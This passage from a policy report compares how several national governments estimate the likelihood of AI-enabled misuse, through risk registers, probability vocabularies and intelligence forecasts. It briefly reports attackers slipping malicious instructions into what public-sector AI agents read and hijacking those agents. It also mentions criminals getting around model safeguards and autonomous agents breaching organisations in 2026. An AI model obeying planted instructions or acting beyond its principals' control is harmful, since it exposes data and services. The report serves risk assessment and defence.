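An official estimate of the likelihood of AI-enabled misuse would most likely be in DSIT's AI risk register. Lord Vallance (2024), a minister, said in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence: Risk Assessment* that the department set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to identify, assess and prepare for AI risks, and introduced the register the same year. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in February 2024, described a new multidisciplinary team that would assess and monitor AI risks across sectors. Saqib Bhatti, answering for the department that month, said this team owns the register and works out which part of government should be responsible for each risk.

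Jarvis gave the fullest recent description of the register's contents in February 2026, when he answered the MP who had asked about loss of control. He said that the register covers "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", including risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. It includes loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis didn't list any kinds of misuse, but a register that covers national security probably includes some.

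Ministers have said little about how officials score the entries. In another answer from February 2024, Bhatti said the team would consider what models can do, how widely people adopt them, how developers release them, who uses them and for what, and how far existing safeguards reduce each risk. These factors overlap with the intent, capability and vulnerability that assessors judge for the NSRA. Feryal Clark, answering for the department in September 2024, said the register helps the government track risks and "reduce their impact and likelihood".

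Officials therefore probably judge both impact and likelihood. Ministers haven't said whether they use numbers, what period a likelihood covers or whether the scale matches the NSRA's. Without a common scale and period, a score of 4 on one register might mean something different on the other. When a member of Parliament asked how many risks were on the register, the department gave no number in its answer, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces.

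In that answer, the department said it would publish the register from spring 2024. A general election in July 2024 brought in a new government. In December, Vallance said only that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks. Jarvis did not mention a public version in February 2026. That month, an MP also asked whether the government would publish an AI security strategy. Narayan replied in March by describing existing work, including AISI's, but did not commit to publishing one.

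There is good reason to keep some entries secret, because details of how AI could assist an attack might be useful to attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the scoring scale. The Cabinet Office publishes the bands it uses for the NSRA but withholds its most sensitive scenarios, and DSIT could do the same.

### Test results and likelihood scores

AISI does publish numbers on how well models perform in tests, which are evidence about capability. When its trends report came out, ministers presented it as "putting hard numbers behind a discussion often driven by speculation", in the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

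In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) published an evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The institute found continued improvement in capture-the-flag challenges, where a model has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a system built for the purpose. It also found significant improvement in attack simulations, where a model has to complete a sequence of steps, as an intruder would when moving through an organisation's network.

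A modest gain in reliability at each step can make a model much more likely to complete a multi-step attack. If an attack has ten steps and the model can't recover from a mistake, a 90% chance of success at each step gives it a 35% chance of completing the attack (0.9¹⁰). At 95% per step, that chance rises to 60%.

Success rates measured over few attempts are also imprecise. If a model completed a simulated attack in 4 of 10 attempts, the measured rate would be 40%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%. The rate would apply only to that simulation and would not measure how likely anyone is to attack a British network.

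Turning such a result into a register score takes several more estimates. In the earlier invented example, an attack had a 4% likelihood (a score of 3), and the group had a 20% chance of being capable of it. Now suppose that a model completes the simulated attack 40% of the time, that the group has a 30% chance of getting around the developer's safeguards, and that success in the simulation has a 25% chance of carrying over to a real network. AI would make the group capable in some of the 80% of cases where it otherwise would not be:

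0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 2.4%

The chance that the group is capable rises from 20% to 22.4%, and the total rises from 4% to about 4.5%, so the score stays at 3. If the group had an equally good model with no safeguards, the total would be 5.6% and the score would rise to 4. The test result is the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because of an assumption about safeguards.

No public document shows officials making this kind of calculation or using an AISI result to set a likelihood score. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the government described AISI's contribution to risk assessment in general when it told the House of Lords in January 2026 that AISI helps it identify and assess emerging risks and that the findings will inform regulators.

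The closest thing to a link is a job advertisement, *AI Risk Analysis Lead*, in which the AI Security Institute (AISI) sought someone to run a team of up to three analysts and design a quarterly report on AI risks, "tracking emerging risks, impact and likelihood". The team would draw on AISI's technical work and cooperate with the "wider assessment community". If the institute has produced this report, officials could be using it to turn test results into likelihoods. But the advertisement only describes a plan, and it doesn't mention the NSRA or a scoring method. Risk owners may already see AISI's results when they score attacks for the classified assessment, but the public cannot check this.

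### The October 2026 measures

On 12 October 2026 the government announced measures to strengthen cyber defences, examine stronger legal protections and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported that the work would extend two pilots in which officials had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. AISI was also testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

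Narayan, the AI minister, said in his speech that it was "likely, if not inevitable" that the UK would suffer a major cyber attack similar to a recent breach of Australian health care, ITPro reported. On the PHIA yardstick, "likely" means 55% to 75%, and "inevitable" is stronger than the yardstick's highest term. His warning can't be compared with the register's two-year likelihoods, because he gave no period for it and a speech isn't an intelligence assessment.

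Ministers are considering a system for identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, alongside the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Of the measures under consideration, this one could help future assessments most. Assessors now have no count of how often AI plays a part in attacks or how often defenders stop them, and regular reports would give them one. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services. An operator may know that someone broke into its network without knowing whether the intruder used AI. The company that runs the model is more likely to have that evidence, but it would not have to report it if the system covered only those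 operators.

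## National risk registers in other countries

The UK government estimates the likelihood of the attacks in its register as a percentage range over two years. Luxembourg scores attacks on the same scale as floods. Switzerland publishes frequencies for floods but declines to give them for attacks. The Netherlands deals with AI mainly in documents outside its general risk analysis.

### Luxembourg: one scale for floods and attacks

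Luxembourg's crisis planning authority, the Haut-Commissariat à la protection nationale (HCPN), assesses national risks every four years. The current edition, HCPN's *Rapport d'évaluation des risques nationaux* (2026), covers 2026 to 2029 and scores 45 risks. Its main purpose is to protect 68 essential services, such as electricity, hospitals and data centres. Experts vote independently and then look for a consensus, and they also draw on historical data. They place natural hazards, accidents and deliberate threats on the same four-point scale:

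| Score | Frequency | Deliberate threats | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1–1% a year | Armed conflict | Earthquake, destruction of a dam |
| 2 | 1–10% a year | Terrorism and extremism | Extreme temperatures, general IT failure |
| 3 | 10–100% a year | Espionage, hybrid threats, organised crime | Flood, pandemic |
| 4 | Once a year or more | Cyber threat | None |

If the chance of terrorism stayed at 1% to 10% a year, it would be about 2% to 19% over two years, which spans scores 3 and 4 on the UK scale. But the percentages are only a loose guide to what the experts meant, because each level also has a written description that experts can use to justify a score instead. HCPN also warns that the numbers on such a scale stand for categories rather than absolute frequencies.

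It's also unclear what kind of attack the scores refer to, because HCPN lists the threats by name without describing scenarios. A "cyber threat" that occurs at least once a year must include fairly ordinary attacks, so its score can't be compared with the UK's 5% to 25% likelihood for a severe attack on infrastructure. CBRN attacks have no entry of their own and presumably belong under terrorism, whose score for harm to people corresponds to 100 to 1,000 dead or injured, or to significant social tensions. A deliberately started pandemic would kill or injure far more people than that.

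HCPN rates impact from 1 to 4 on six criteria: people, environment, economy, geographic extent, duration, and how easily the country could replace the lost service. In all 45 entries, the overall impact equals the highest of these ratings. The cyber threat, for example, is rated 1 for people (fewer than ten affected) and 2 for the economy (losses of €35 million to €350 million), but its overall impact is 3, "serious", because its effects would be nationwide.

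Unlike the UK, Luxembourg then combines impact and likelihood into one figure:

risk = impact² × interdependence coefficient × likelihood

The coefficient runs from 1.1 to 1.4 and is higher for sectors that many others depend on. HCPN squares the impact to give more weight to rare but severe events. A pandemic, with an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 3, scores between 52.8 and 67.2. The cyber threat, with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4, scores between 39.6 and 50.4, so the pandemic ranks higher whichever coefficients apply.

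The formula multiplies scores rather than the quantities behind them, so the result is not an expected loss. By HCPN's bands, cyber attacks are at least ten times as frequent as terrorism, but their likelihood score is only twice as high, at 4 rather than 2. If AI made a terrorist attack ten times as likely and moved its score from 2 to 3, the calculated risk would rise by only 50%. The cyber threat already has the highest likelihood score, so its score can't rise even if attacks become more frequent.

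AI is one of eight "emerging risks", alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and political instability. HCPN gives none of the eight a likelihood or impact score and doesn't explain why. The AI entry consists only of the words "artificial intelligence", which could cover misuse, malfunction or both. HCPN plans to make more use of incident reports from operators of essential services, and these could eventually show how often AI plays a part in attacks.

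### Switzerland: plausibility instead of probability

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS) updates its national risk analysis every five years. According to its *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), about 265 experts contributed to the latest round, which covers 44 hazards. For each hazard, officials outline a "considerable", a "large" and an "extreme" scenario, but they fully assess only the large one.

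BABS's *Methode zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026) contains two separate scales. For natural hazards, accidents and other events that nobody causes on purpose, experts estimate how often the scenario would occur. The eight frequency classes run from less than once in 30,000 years (a chance below 0.033% over ten years) to at least once in 30 years (28% or more over ten years). This scale distinguishes between rare catastrophes far better than the UK's or Luxembourg's, but BABS doesn't use it for attacks.

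For deliberate acts, experts instead rate how plausible the scenario is, from 1 to 5 in half steps. They average two ratings:

- Intent and capability. Assessors look at current intelligence about possible attackers and at comparable attacks anywhere in the world, including foiled ones. The Federal Intelligence Service alone rates the intelligence on terrorist scenarios, and the Federal Office for Cybersecurity does the same for cyber attacks.
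- Feasibility. Assessors look at the knowledge, equipment and materials that an attack requires, the dangers of handling them, and the people, money, training and preparation time involved. They judge this without reference to any particular group.

AI fits most naturally under feasibility, since it could reduce the knowledge and training that an attack requires. For example, a hypothetical scenario rated 3 for intent and 2 for feasibility would have an index of 2.5, or "partly plausible". If AI raised feasibility to 3, the index would rise to 3.0, or "fairly plausible". The change would show that the attack had become easier, but not whether it had become 10% or ten times more likely.

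Averaging also gives a different result from the multiplication used earlier to illustrate the UK method. If a group clearly wants to carry out an attack (5) that is extremely hard to mount (1), the average is 3, the same as for an attack rated 3 on both counts. Multiplying probabilities would instead give a total near zero, because the group has almost no chance of being able to mount the attack. If AI raised that chance from 1% to 20%, the total would rise twentyfold. On the Swiss index, an increase in feasibility from 1 to 3 would raise the attack's score from 3 to 4.

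### Damage in francs, and the missing extreme case

BABS measures impact with twelve indicators, converts them all into money and adds them up. A death counts as 7.4 million francs, a life-threatening injury as 500,000 francs, and a day on which one person lacks a vital supply such as drinking water as 500 francs. A permanent, severe loss of public trust in the state counts as 87 billion francs, about as much as 11,800 deaths, so an attack that killed few people could still rank very high.

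The Swiss method measures impact in francs, with no top band. Counting deaths alone, an attack that killed 1,500 people would cost 11.1 billion francs and one that killed 15,000 would cost 111 billion, but both would get the highest UK impact score. If AI made an attack more lethal, the Swiss method should therefore be better at showing the difference.

In practice, the choice of scenario works against this. A "large" attack is serious but manageable enough to plan for, such as BABS's example of a terrorist attack with chemical weapons. An attack that would be catastrophic for the whole country would count as "extreme" and would not get a full assessment. BABS argues that the huge damage from extreme, rare events could distort priorities without helping anyone prepare. That is reasonable for a civil protection agency, but it leaves out the cases that cause most concern about AI and biological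 weapons.

### Why Switzerland gives no likelihood for attacks

BABS does not estimate the probability of deliberate acts, for two reasons. Attackers are unpredictable, because their readiness to act changes, they respond to new security measures, and the threat can shift quickly. There are also usually too few past cases for statistics. BABS cites a 2011 paper by Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox on how probabilistic methods can mislead terrorism analysts.

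The shortage of cases isn't a convincing reason on its own not to estimate the chance of an attack. BABS assigns frequencies to accidents and natural events even when only a few are known worldwide, and it relies on expert judgement when data are inadequate. Experts could do the same for attacks and give a wide range for their estimates.

A better reason is that attackers, unlike floods, can adapt to defences. A terrorist group may choose another target when guards appear, so an average frequency over centuries would mean little. This is an argument against long-run frequencies, though, and the UK estimates the chance of an attack over only two years and publishes its uncertainty. An official estimate of a 1% to 5% chance in that period may be wrong, but a minister can compare it with the chance of an accident and weigh it against the damage an attack would do.

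BABS accepts that its results can't be used to compare the likelihood of attacks with that of other events. It rates attacks by plausibility and other events by frequency, and plots them on separate charts, so readers can compare only the damage. Planners need to compare likelihood when they choose between preventing attacks and preventing accidents. They don't need to for measures that help with both, such as protective suits, which are useful after a laboratory accident or a chemical attack.

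On balance, the UK practice is more useful for setting priorities, as long as readers treat the percentages as rough judgements. The Swiss ratings are better for identifying where AI has had an effect, because they separate intent from feasibility. A single register could publish both, since UK officials already judge intent, capability and vulnerability before setting a percentage.

### AI in the Swiss analysis

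In the latest round, BABS added three scenarios, which cover heavy rain, a rockslide and a gas shortage. None concerns AI. BABS also removed an attack on dangerous goods carried by rail, because slower trains and stronger tank wagons had made it practically impossible. Better safeguards on AI models could lower the feasibility rating of AI-enabled misuse in the same way.

The Swiss analysis treats AI as a background trend. *Trendanalyse Bevölkerungsschutz 2035* (2024), a study by the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, lists "big data and artificial intelligence" as one of twelve trends that affect civil protection. BABS uses the study to choose hazards and revise scenarios. In its research plan for 2025 to 2028, BABS also warns that the rapid spread of modern technology increases the danger of people misusing drones, AI or cyber weapons. BABS does not rate trends or warnings of this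 kind on its plausibility scale.

### The Netherlands and Ireland: AI in separate assessments

The Dutch government's general analysis, *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), covers terrorism and cyber threats alongside natural disasters and infectious diseases, and plots the overall results by likelihood and impact. None of its ten chapters on threats is about AI. The government's security strategy for 2023 to 2029 is still based on this analysis.

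The two Dutch intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, and the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV) published *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* in December 2024. They organised it by the national interests that AI could harm, including territorial, physical and economic security, and the part on territorial security covers cyber attackers' use of language models. According to Security Management's *AI versterkt bestaande dreigingen voor nationale veiligheid*, their main conclusion was that it is "very likely" that AI strengthens existing threats.

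Like the UK forecast on AI and cyber attacks, that judgement describes a trend, not the likelihood of an attack. A year later, NCTV's *Cybersecurity Assessment Netherlands 2025* (2025) said that generative AI makes it easier for malicious actors to attack on a larger scale. This statement suggests more attacks or more victims but doesn't estimate the number of either.

Ireland's National Cyber Risk Assessment identified AI as a systemic risk. The country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) followed it with the *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the AI systems that public bodies use. It focuses mainly on the risk that attackers will exploit these systems, for example by inserting malicious instructions into what a model reads. AI agents are a particular concern because they often have privileged access to databases and other tools. An intruder who took over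 an agent could use it to steal data or disrupt services. A register that covers only the AI tools attackers bring with them would omit this kind of AI-enabled misuse, in which the attacker uses the victim's own AI.

### How the method changes the result

| Country | How it rates attacks | Where AI appears | Form of assessment for AI-enabled misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Score from 1 to 4, on the same scale as natural hazards | "Emerging risk" without a score | Qualitative, and no more than a label |
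| Switzerland | Plausibility from 1 to 5, without a probability | Background trend | Qualitative |
| Netherlands | Likelihood and impact | Separate AI analysis and cyber assessment | Qualitative, with the phrase "very likely" for a general trend |

When AI makes an attack more likely, one country's score may rise while another's stays the same, even if both score the attack numerically. If AI doubled an attack's yearly chance from 2% to 4%, the chance over two years would rise from about 4% to 8%. The UK score would go from 3 to 4, but Luxembourg's would stay at 2. If the yearly chance instead rose from 6% to 12%, Luxembourg's score would go from 2 to 3, but the UK's would stay at 4 because the two-year chance would rise only from about 12% to 23%. In either case, the Swiss index would change only if assessors rated the attack higher for intent or feasibility.

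## Intelligence assessments that use words of probability

Intelligence agencies assess threats in prose, using probability words such as "likely", and rarely place them on a grid. Their analysts draw on secret reports, published research and information from companies, and sometimes state how confident they are in the evidence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published several such judgements about AI and cyber attacks. US agencies have published far less precise ones.

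### The same words in London and Washington

American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US government's standard for intelligence analysis. It has a table of probability words like the UK's PHIA yardstick, but the ranges differ:

| US term | US range | Nearest UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
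| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales differ most on "unlikely". American analysts would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility", and a minister would probably react differently to the two phrases. The British ranges also have gaps between them, unlike the American ones, so a British analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to move the estimate up or down before any term applies.

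The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. A sentence such as "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread.

### What the NCSC forecast for 2027

In May 2025 the centre published NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which covers the use of AI to break into computer systems. Its analysts drew on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. The main judgements, with the percentages that the PHIA yardstick gives for each term, were these:

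| Judgement | Term | Range | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, so attacks will become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Trend |
| AI tools will give more states and other groups the means to break into systems | Highly likely | 80–90% | Trend |
| Criminals will use AI more by 2027 | Highly likely | 80–90% | Trend with a date |
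| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Conditional trend |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will be developed by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% | Event |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | up to 5% | Event |

Most of the strong probability terms describe trends. NCSC analysts were almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws before system owners fix them, and that the time between disclosure of a flaw and its first exploitation, already down to days, would shrink further. They expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service, which would give novices some uplift "from a low base". They gave no separate confidence ratings but warned that "technical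 surprise is likely".

The judgement about critical systems is a conditional estimate and is easy to misquote. Suppose the chance of greater vulnerability is 45% if defences lag and 10% if they don't, and that defences have a 60% chance of lagging:

0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 31%

The overall chance would then be "unlikely". A newspaper that dropped the condition and kept "realistic possibility" would overstate the risk.

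### Trends and dated events

A forecast that AI will make attacks more frequent is hard to check. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the two years to January 2026. To check this, someone would need to count attacks before and after, and estimate how many would have happened without AI, which no one can observe. NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. That total could rise because attackers used AI, because more victims reported attacks, or because a few criminal groups were more active.

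A forecast that a defined event will happen by a date can be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If "unlikely" stands for 30%, the judgement about fully automated attacks would score:

- (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if nobody develops such attacks in time.
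- (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if somebody does.

A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25 either way, so the analysts beat that forecaster only if the event fails to happen.

This judgement is the clearest of the set, but it is still open to argument. The analysts explained that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". No person directed the OpenAI and Anthropic agents at the organisations they breached in 2026, so one could fairly call those breaches fully automated. The analysts did not define "advanced", so whether the breaches qualify is a matter of opinion, and "to 2027" could mean the start or end of that year. The breaches do suggest that automation had gone further by mid-2026 than most people who read "unlikely" would have expected.

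A hospital deciding whether to replace old software needs to know whether the danger is growing, and "almost certainly" is a good enough answer. But a trend claim is a poor basis for a register score, because an increase can be almost certain and still tiny. The 2024 judgement would have been correct even if AI had raised the number of attacks only from 1,000 to 1,010 a year.

### The ransomware forecast for 2028

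The centre came closer to making a scorable claim in its annual review of 3 November 2026. Its analysts judged it "highly likely" (80% to 90%) that a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware by 2028, according to *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* has the same wording and mentions power stations, airports and hospitals as possible targets.

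The probability depends on whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2028, which are about 14 and 26 months from early November 2026. If the chance is 85% over 26 months and the monthly risk is constant, it is only about 64% over 14 months, which would be "likely" rather than "highly likely". The headline of NCSC's press release *Cyber chief* (2026) refers to attacks "within two years", so the end of 2028 is the better reading.

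The centre's 80% forecast is compatible with the National Risk Register, which gives a severe attack on a water company's control systems a 5% to 25% chance over two years, because the two figures describe different events. The centre's forecast comes true if criminals attack any critical operator in any sector and AI-powered malware plays a part, even if the operator recovers in a day. The register's scenario covers only attacks that disrupt a water company's control systems and take several months to recover from, but the attacker can use any tools.

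An invented example shows that both can hold. Suppose criminals using AI-powered malware mount an average of 1.9 ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure every two years. If the attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−1.9) = 85%

Now suppose that one in ten of these attacks hits a water company, and that one in ten of those disrupts its control systems for months. The average number of severe water attacks from this source is 1.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019. Hostile states, and criminals who don't use AI, add another 0.08. The chance of at least one severe attack is then:

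1 − e^(−0.099) = 9%

The first figure counts as "highly likely", and the second falls in the register's 5% to 25% band. If the number of AI-assisted ransomware attacks doubled, the first would rise to 98%, or "almost certain". The second would rise only to 11%, which is in the same band, so its score wouldn't change.

The ransomware forecast also gives little indication of how much harm AI adds. If "AI-powered malware" includes code that a model merely helped to write, the forecast could come true through attacks that would have happened anyway. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the coming rise in incidents on old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a far larger scale, and not on AI having "invented new ways to attack us".

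Other statements from the centre in 2026 belong to the same family but aren't interchangeable with this one:

- The summary of its review chapter on AI, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), describes AI as "unlikely" to change hostile actors' basic goals and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Both are trends.
- In a lecture that the defence institute RUSI summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne gave the centre's assessment that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. The lower probability makes sense, because attacks at scale are a more demanding condition than a single ransomware attack.
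- Horne also said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure. That is a judgement about a hidden fact in the present. Intent is one of the three things that register assessors consider for an attack, so an 80% to 90% chance of intent could go with a much lower chance of an attack.

None of these judgements covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, which is outside the centre's work.

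### American assessments

The equivalent American document is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the intelligence agencies prepare for Congress. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) concentrated on threats "primarily during the next year", a shorter period than the NCSC's. It devoted a chapter to AI, mostly about competition with China and the supply of advanced chips. Its only statement on misuse was that AI "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design" and to influence offensive and defensive cyber operations. "Potential" is not on the directive's scale, and no later event could prove the statement wrong.

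The chapters on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction, where a reader would look for AI-enabled misuse, don't mention AI. In the cyber chapter, analysts judged that hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, together with ransomware groups, "almost certainly will continue" their activities. They added that ransomware groups are moving to faster, higher-volume attacks. In the weapons chapter, they wrote that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" and listed bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing. Most of that chapter concerns governments with weapons programmes rather than small groups using chatbots.

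American analysts do make checkable claims on some subjects. The same assessment projects that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also states that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese hackers would "probably" cause significant but recoverable disruption to American transport, which means a 55% to 80% chance on the directive's scale. The directive would allow similar judgements about AI, such as the chance that an attack on a US utility within a year will involve an AI agent.

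The absence of AI misuse from the assessment doesn't necessarily mean that its probability is low. The National Intelligence Council, which prepares the assessment, offers policymakers more detail in classified briefings, and the public version may omit judgements that would reveal a source. But the document gives the public no official American figure to compare with the NCSC's 80% to 90%.

The Department of Homeland Security publishes a separate Homeland Threat Assessment on dangers inside the United States. The 2024 edition, released in September 2023, warned that hackers had begun testing malware developed with AI, and that AI had the potential to make attacks larger, faster and harder to detect. The assessment reported the testing as already happening, but its claim about attacks relies on the word "potential," which has the same weakness here as in the intelligence agencies' assessment.

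### How readers understand the words

Analysts can agree on a phrase but mean different probabilities by it. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an early example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

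Official tables have reduced that problem for analysts more than for their readers. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (David Budescu and colleagues, 2014) reports how people in 24 countries interpreted sentences from climate reports that used defined probability words. Readers tended to place the words closer to 50% than their definitions did, and they came nearer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word. Ho and colleagues tested both intelligence and climate terms and found that people understood a vocabulary better when its ranges were based on how readers already use the words than when an official chose them.

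In warnings about AI, a pull towards 50% would lead readers to take the ransomware forecast less seriously than intended, perhaps reading it as 70%, and to take a "remote chance" of a catastrophic biological attack too seriously. If the analyst meant 1% and a reader understood 15%, the reader's estimate of expected deaths would be fifteen times the analyst's.

News coverage of the November 2026 review introduced further errors by changing its wording. Reuters and Infosecurity Magazine reported "highly likely" (80–90%), but techUK's summary used "likely" (55–75%). An Associated Press story on Boston 25 News described AI cyber attacks on infrastructure as "likely" by 2028 and added that these "could" include ransomware. Those two statements are inconsistent with the original. A ransomware attack using AI-powered malware is one kind of AI cyber attack, so if it has at least an 80% chance, the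 wider category must have at least that much. The centre's own headline made the attacks sound more certain, describing the UK as "facing" them with no probability word.

The NCSC prints the probability yardstick near the front of its assessments, where specialists will see it. Putting the percentage range, such as "(80–90%)", after the probability word in each key judgement would add a few characters, and journalists would be more likely to copy it.

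### How accurate the forecasts are

The best public evidence on accuracy comes from Canada, where David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from a government intelligence unit against what happened. The analysts were good at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and their probabilities were close to the actual frequencies. They erred mostly by being too cautious, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policy.

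That result is encouraging for intelligence analysis in general, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of AI threats. The Canadian unit forecast political and security developments abroad, where analysts can draw on years of knowledge of the same governments and armed groups. Analysts of AI threats have to forecast what new models will be able to do and who will use them. If they share the Canadians' caution, a threat they call "likely" could actually be "highly likely".

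Using words instead of numbers also loses some of what good forecasters know. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded a very large set of numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to the ranges in tables like the American one. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. This weakens the PHIA argument that a bare percentage would look more exact than the evidence allows, at least for people with a proven record. The argument is stronger for AI threats, because few analysts have such a record there.

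No track record is likely to show whether forecasts of catastrophic attacks are accurate. Suppose an agency made 100 separate forecasts of rare attacks, each with a stated chance of 1%, and none of the attacks happened. That result would have a 37% chance if the forecasts were right and a 90% chance if the true figure were 0.1%, so it would barely help analysts tell which figure was correct. Analysts could build a record faster by forecasting more common events that could lead up to such an attack, such as whether police will charge anyone in the next year with using an AI model to seek a biological agent, or whether a ransomware group will be caught running an AI agent without human direction.

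## US government reports on AI, mass-casualty weapons and infrastructure

The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment contains one sentence on AI misuse. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote a 24-page report for President Biden on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Federal agencies also assessed the risks that AI posed to power, water, transport and other infrastructure, and congressional auditors checked how well the agencies measured those risks. Biden had ordered the DHS report and the infrastructure assessments in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023.

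### The report on AI and CBRN weapons

In his order (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, with "a particular focus on biological weapons". The secretary had to consult the Secretary of Energy, the director of the White House science office, and experts from the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, universities and independent model-testing organisations. Biden wanted to know which types of AI model could pose CBRN risks to the United States, how the government should oversee them, and how AI could help counter CBRN weapons.

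Officials could fulfil this part of the order by describing the dangerous models and proposing what to do about them, without estimating a probability.

The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report under Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan. *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024), in CDO Magazine, lists contributors that match the groups Biden had named, including the private laboratories. AI companies therefore helped assess the dangers of their own products. They knew the models best, but they had a commercial interest in light regulation.

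DHS (2024) announced on 29 April that it had submitted the report. The report became public on 21 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

### Findings on each type of weapon

The office concentrated on chemical and biological weapons because AI had made more progress in chemistry and biology, Callahan told Nover in an interview for *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*. She said some models already contained relevant chemical and biological information. The Energy Department, which specialises in radiological and nuclear threats, was preparing a separate classified report. The public therefore has detailed findings on only two of the four types of weapon, but this doesn't mean officials thought AI-assisted nuclear or radiological attacks were less likely.

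DHS's central finding was that AI lowers the barrier to entry. Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that publicly available models were already helping scientists design molecules and understand how proteins and toxins interact. DHS thought the same help could make it easier to plan and carry out chemical and biological attacks. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes officials as writing that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland".

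They also described obstacles for attackers. Some chemical and biological models failed often, made things up or relied on questionable data, although officials expected accuracy to improve. Attackers also needed a laboratory. However, Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported a warning that someone could use "cloud labs", where customers run experiments remotely, to develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. Callahan told Nover that physically creating a weapon "remains hard" and that she had become "more sanguine" after studying AI in depth.

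Her reassurance applied to the models of early 2024, before the UK's AI Security Institute found models helping non-experts with laboratory work.

DHS also wrote that known weaknesses in US biological and chemical security rules, combined with more use of AI, "could increase the likelihood of both intentional and unintentional dangerous research outcomes". The statement gives no baseline likelihood, size of increase or time period. It covers accidents as well as deliberate harm, so it can't serve even as a qualitative estimate of misuse.

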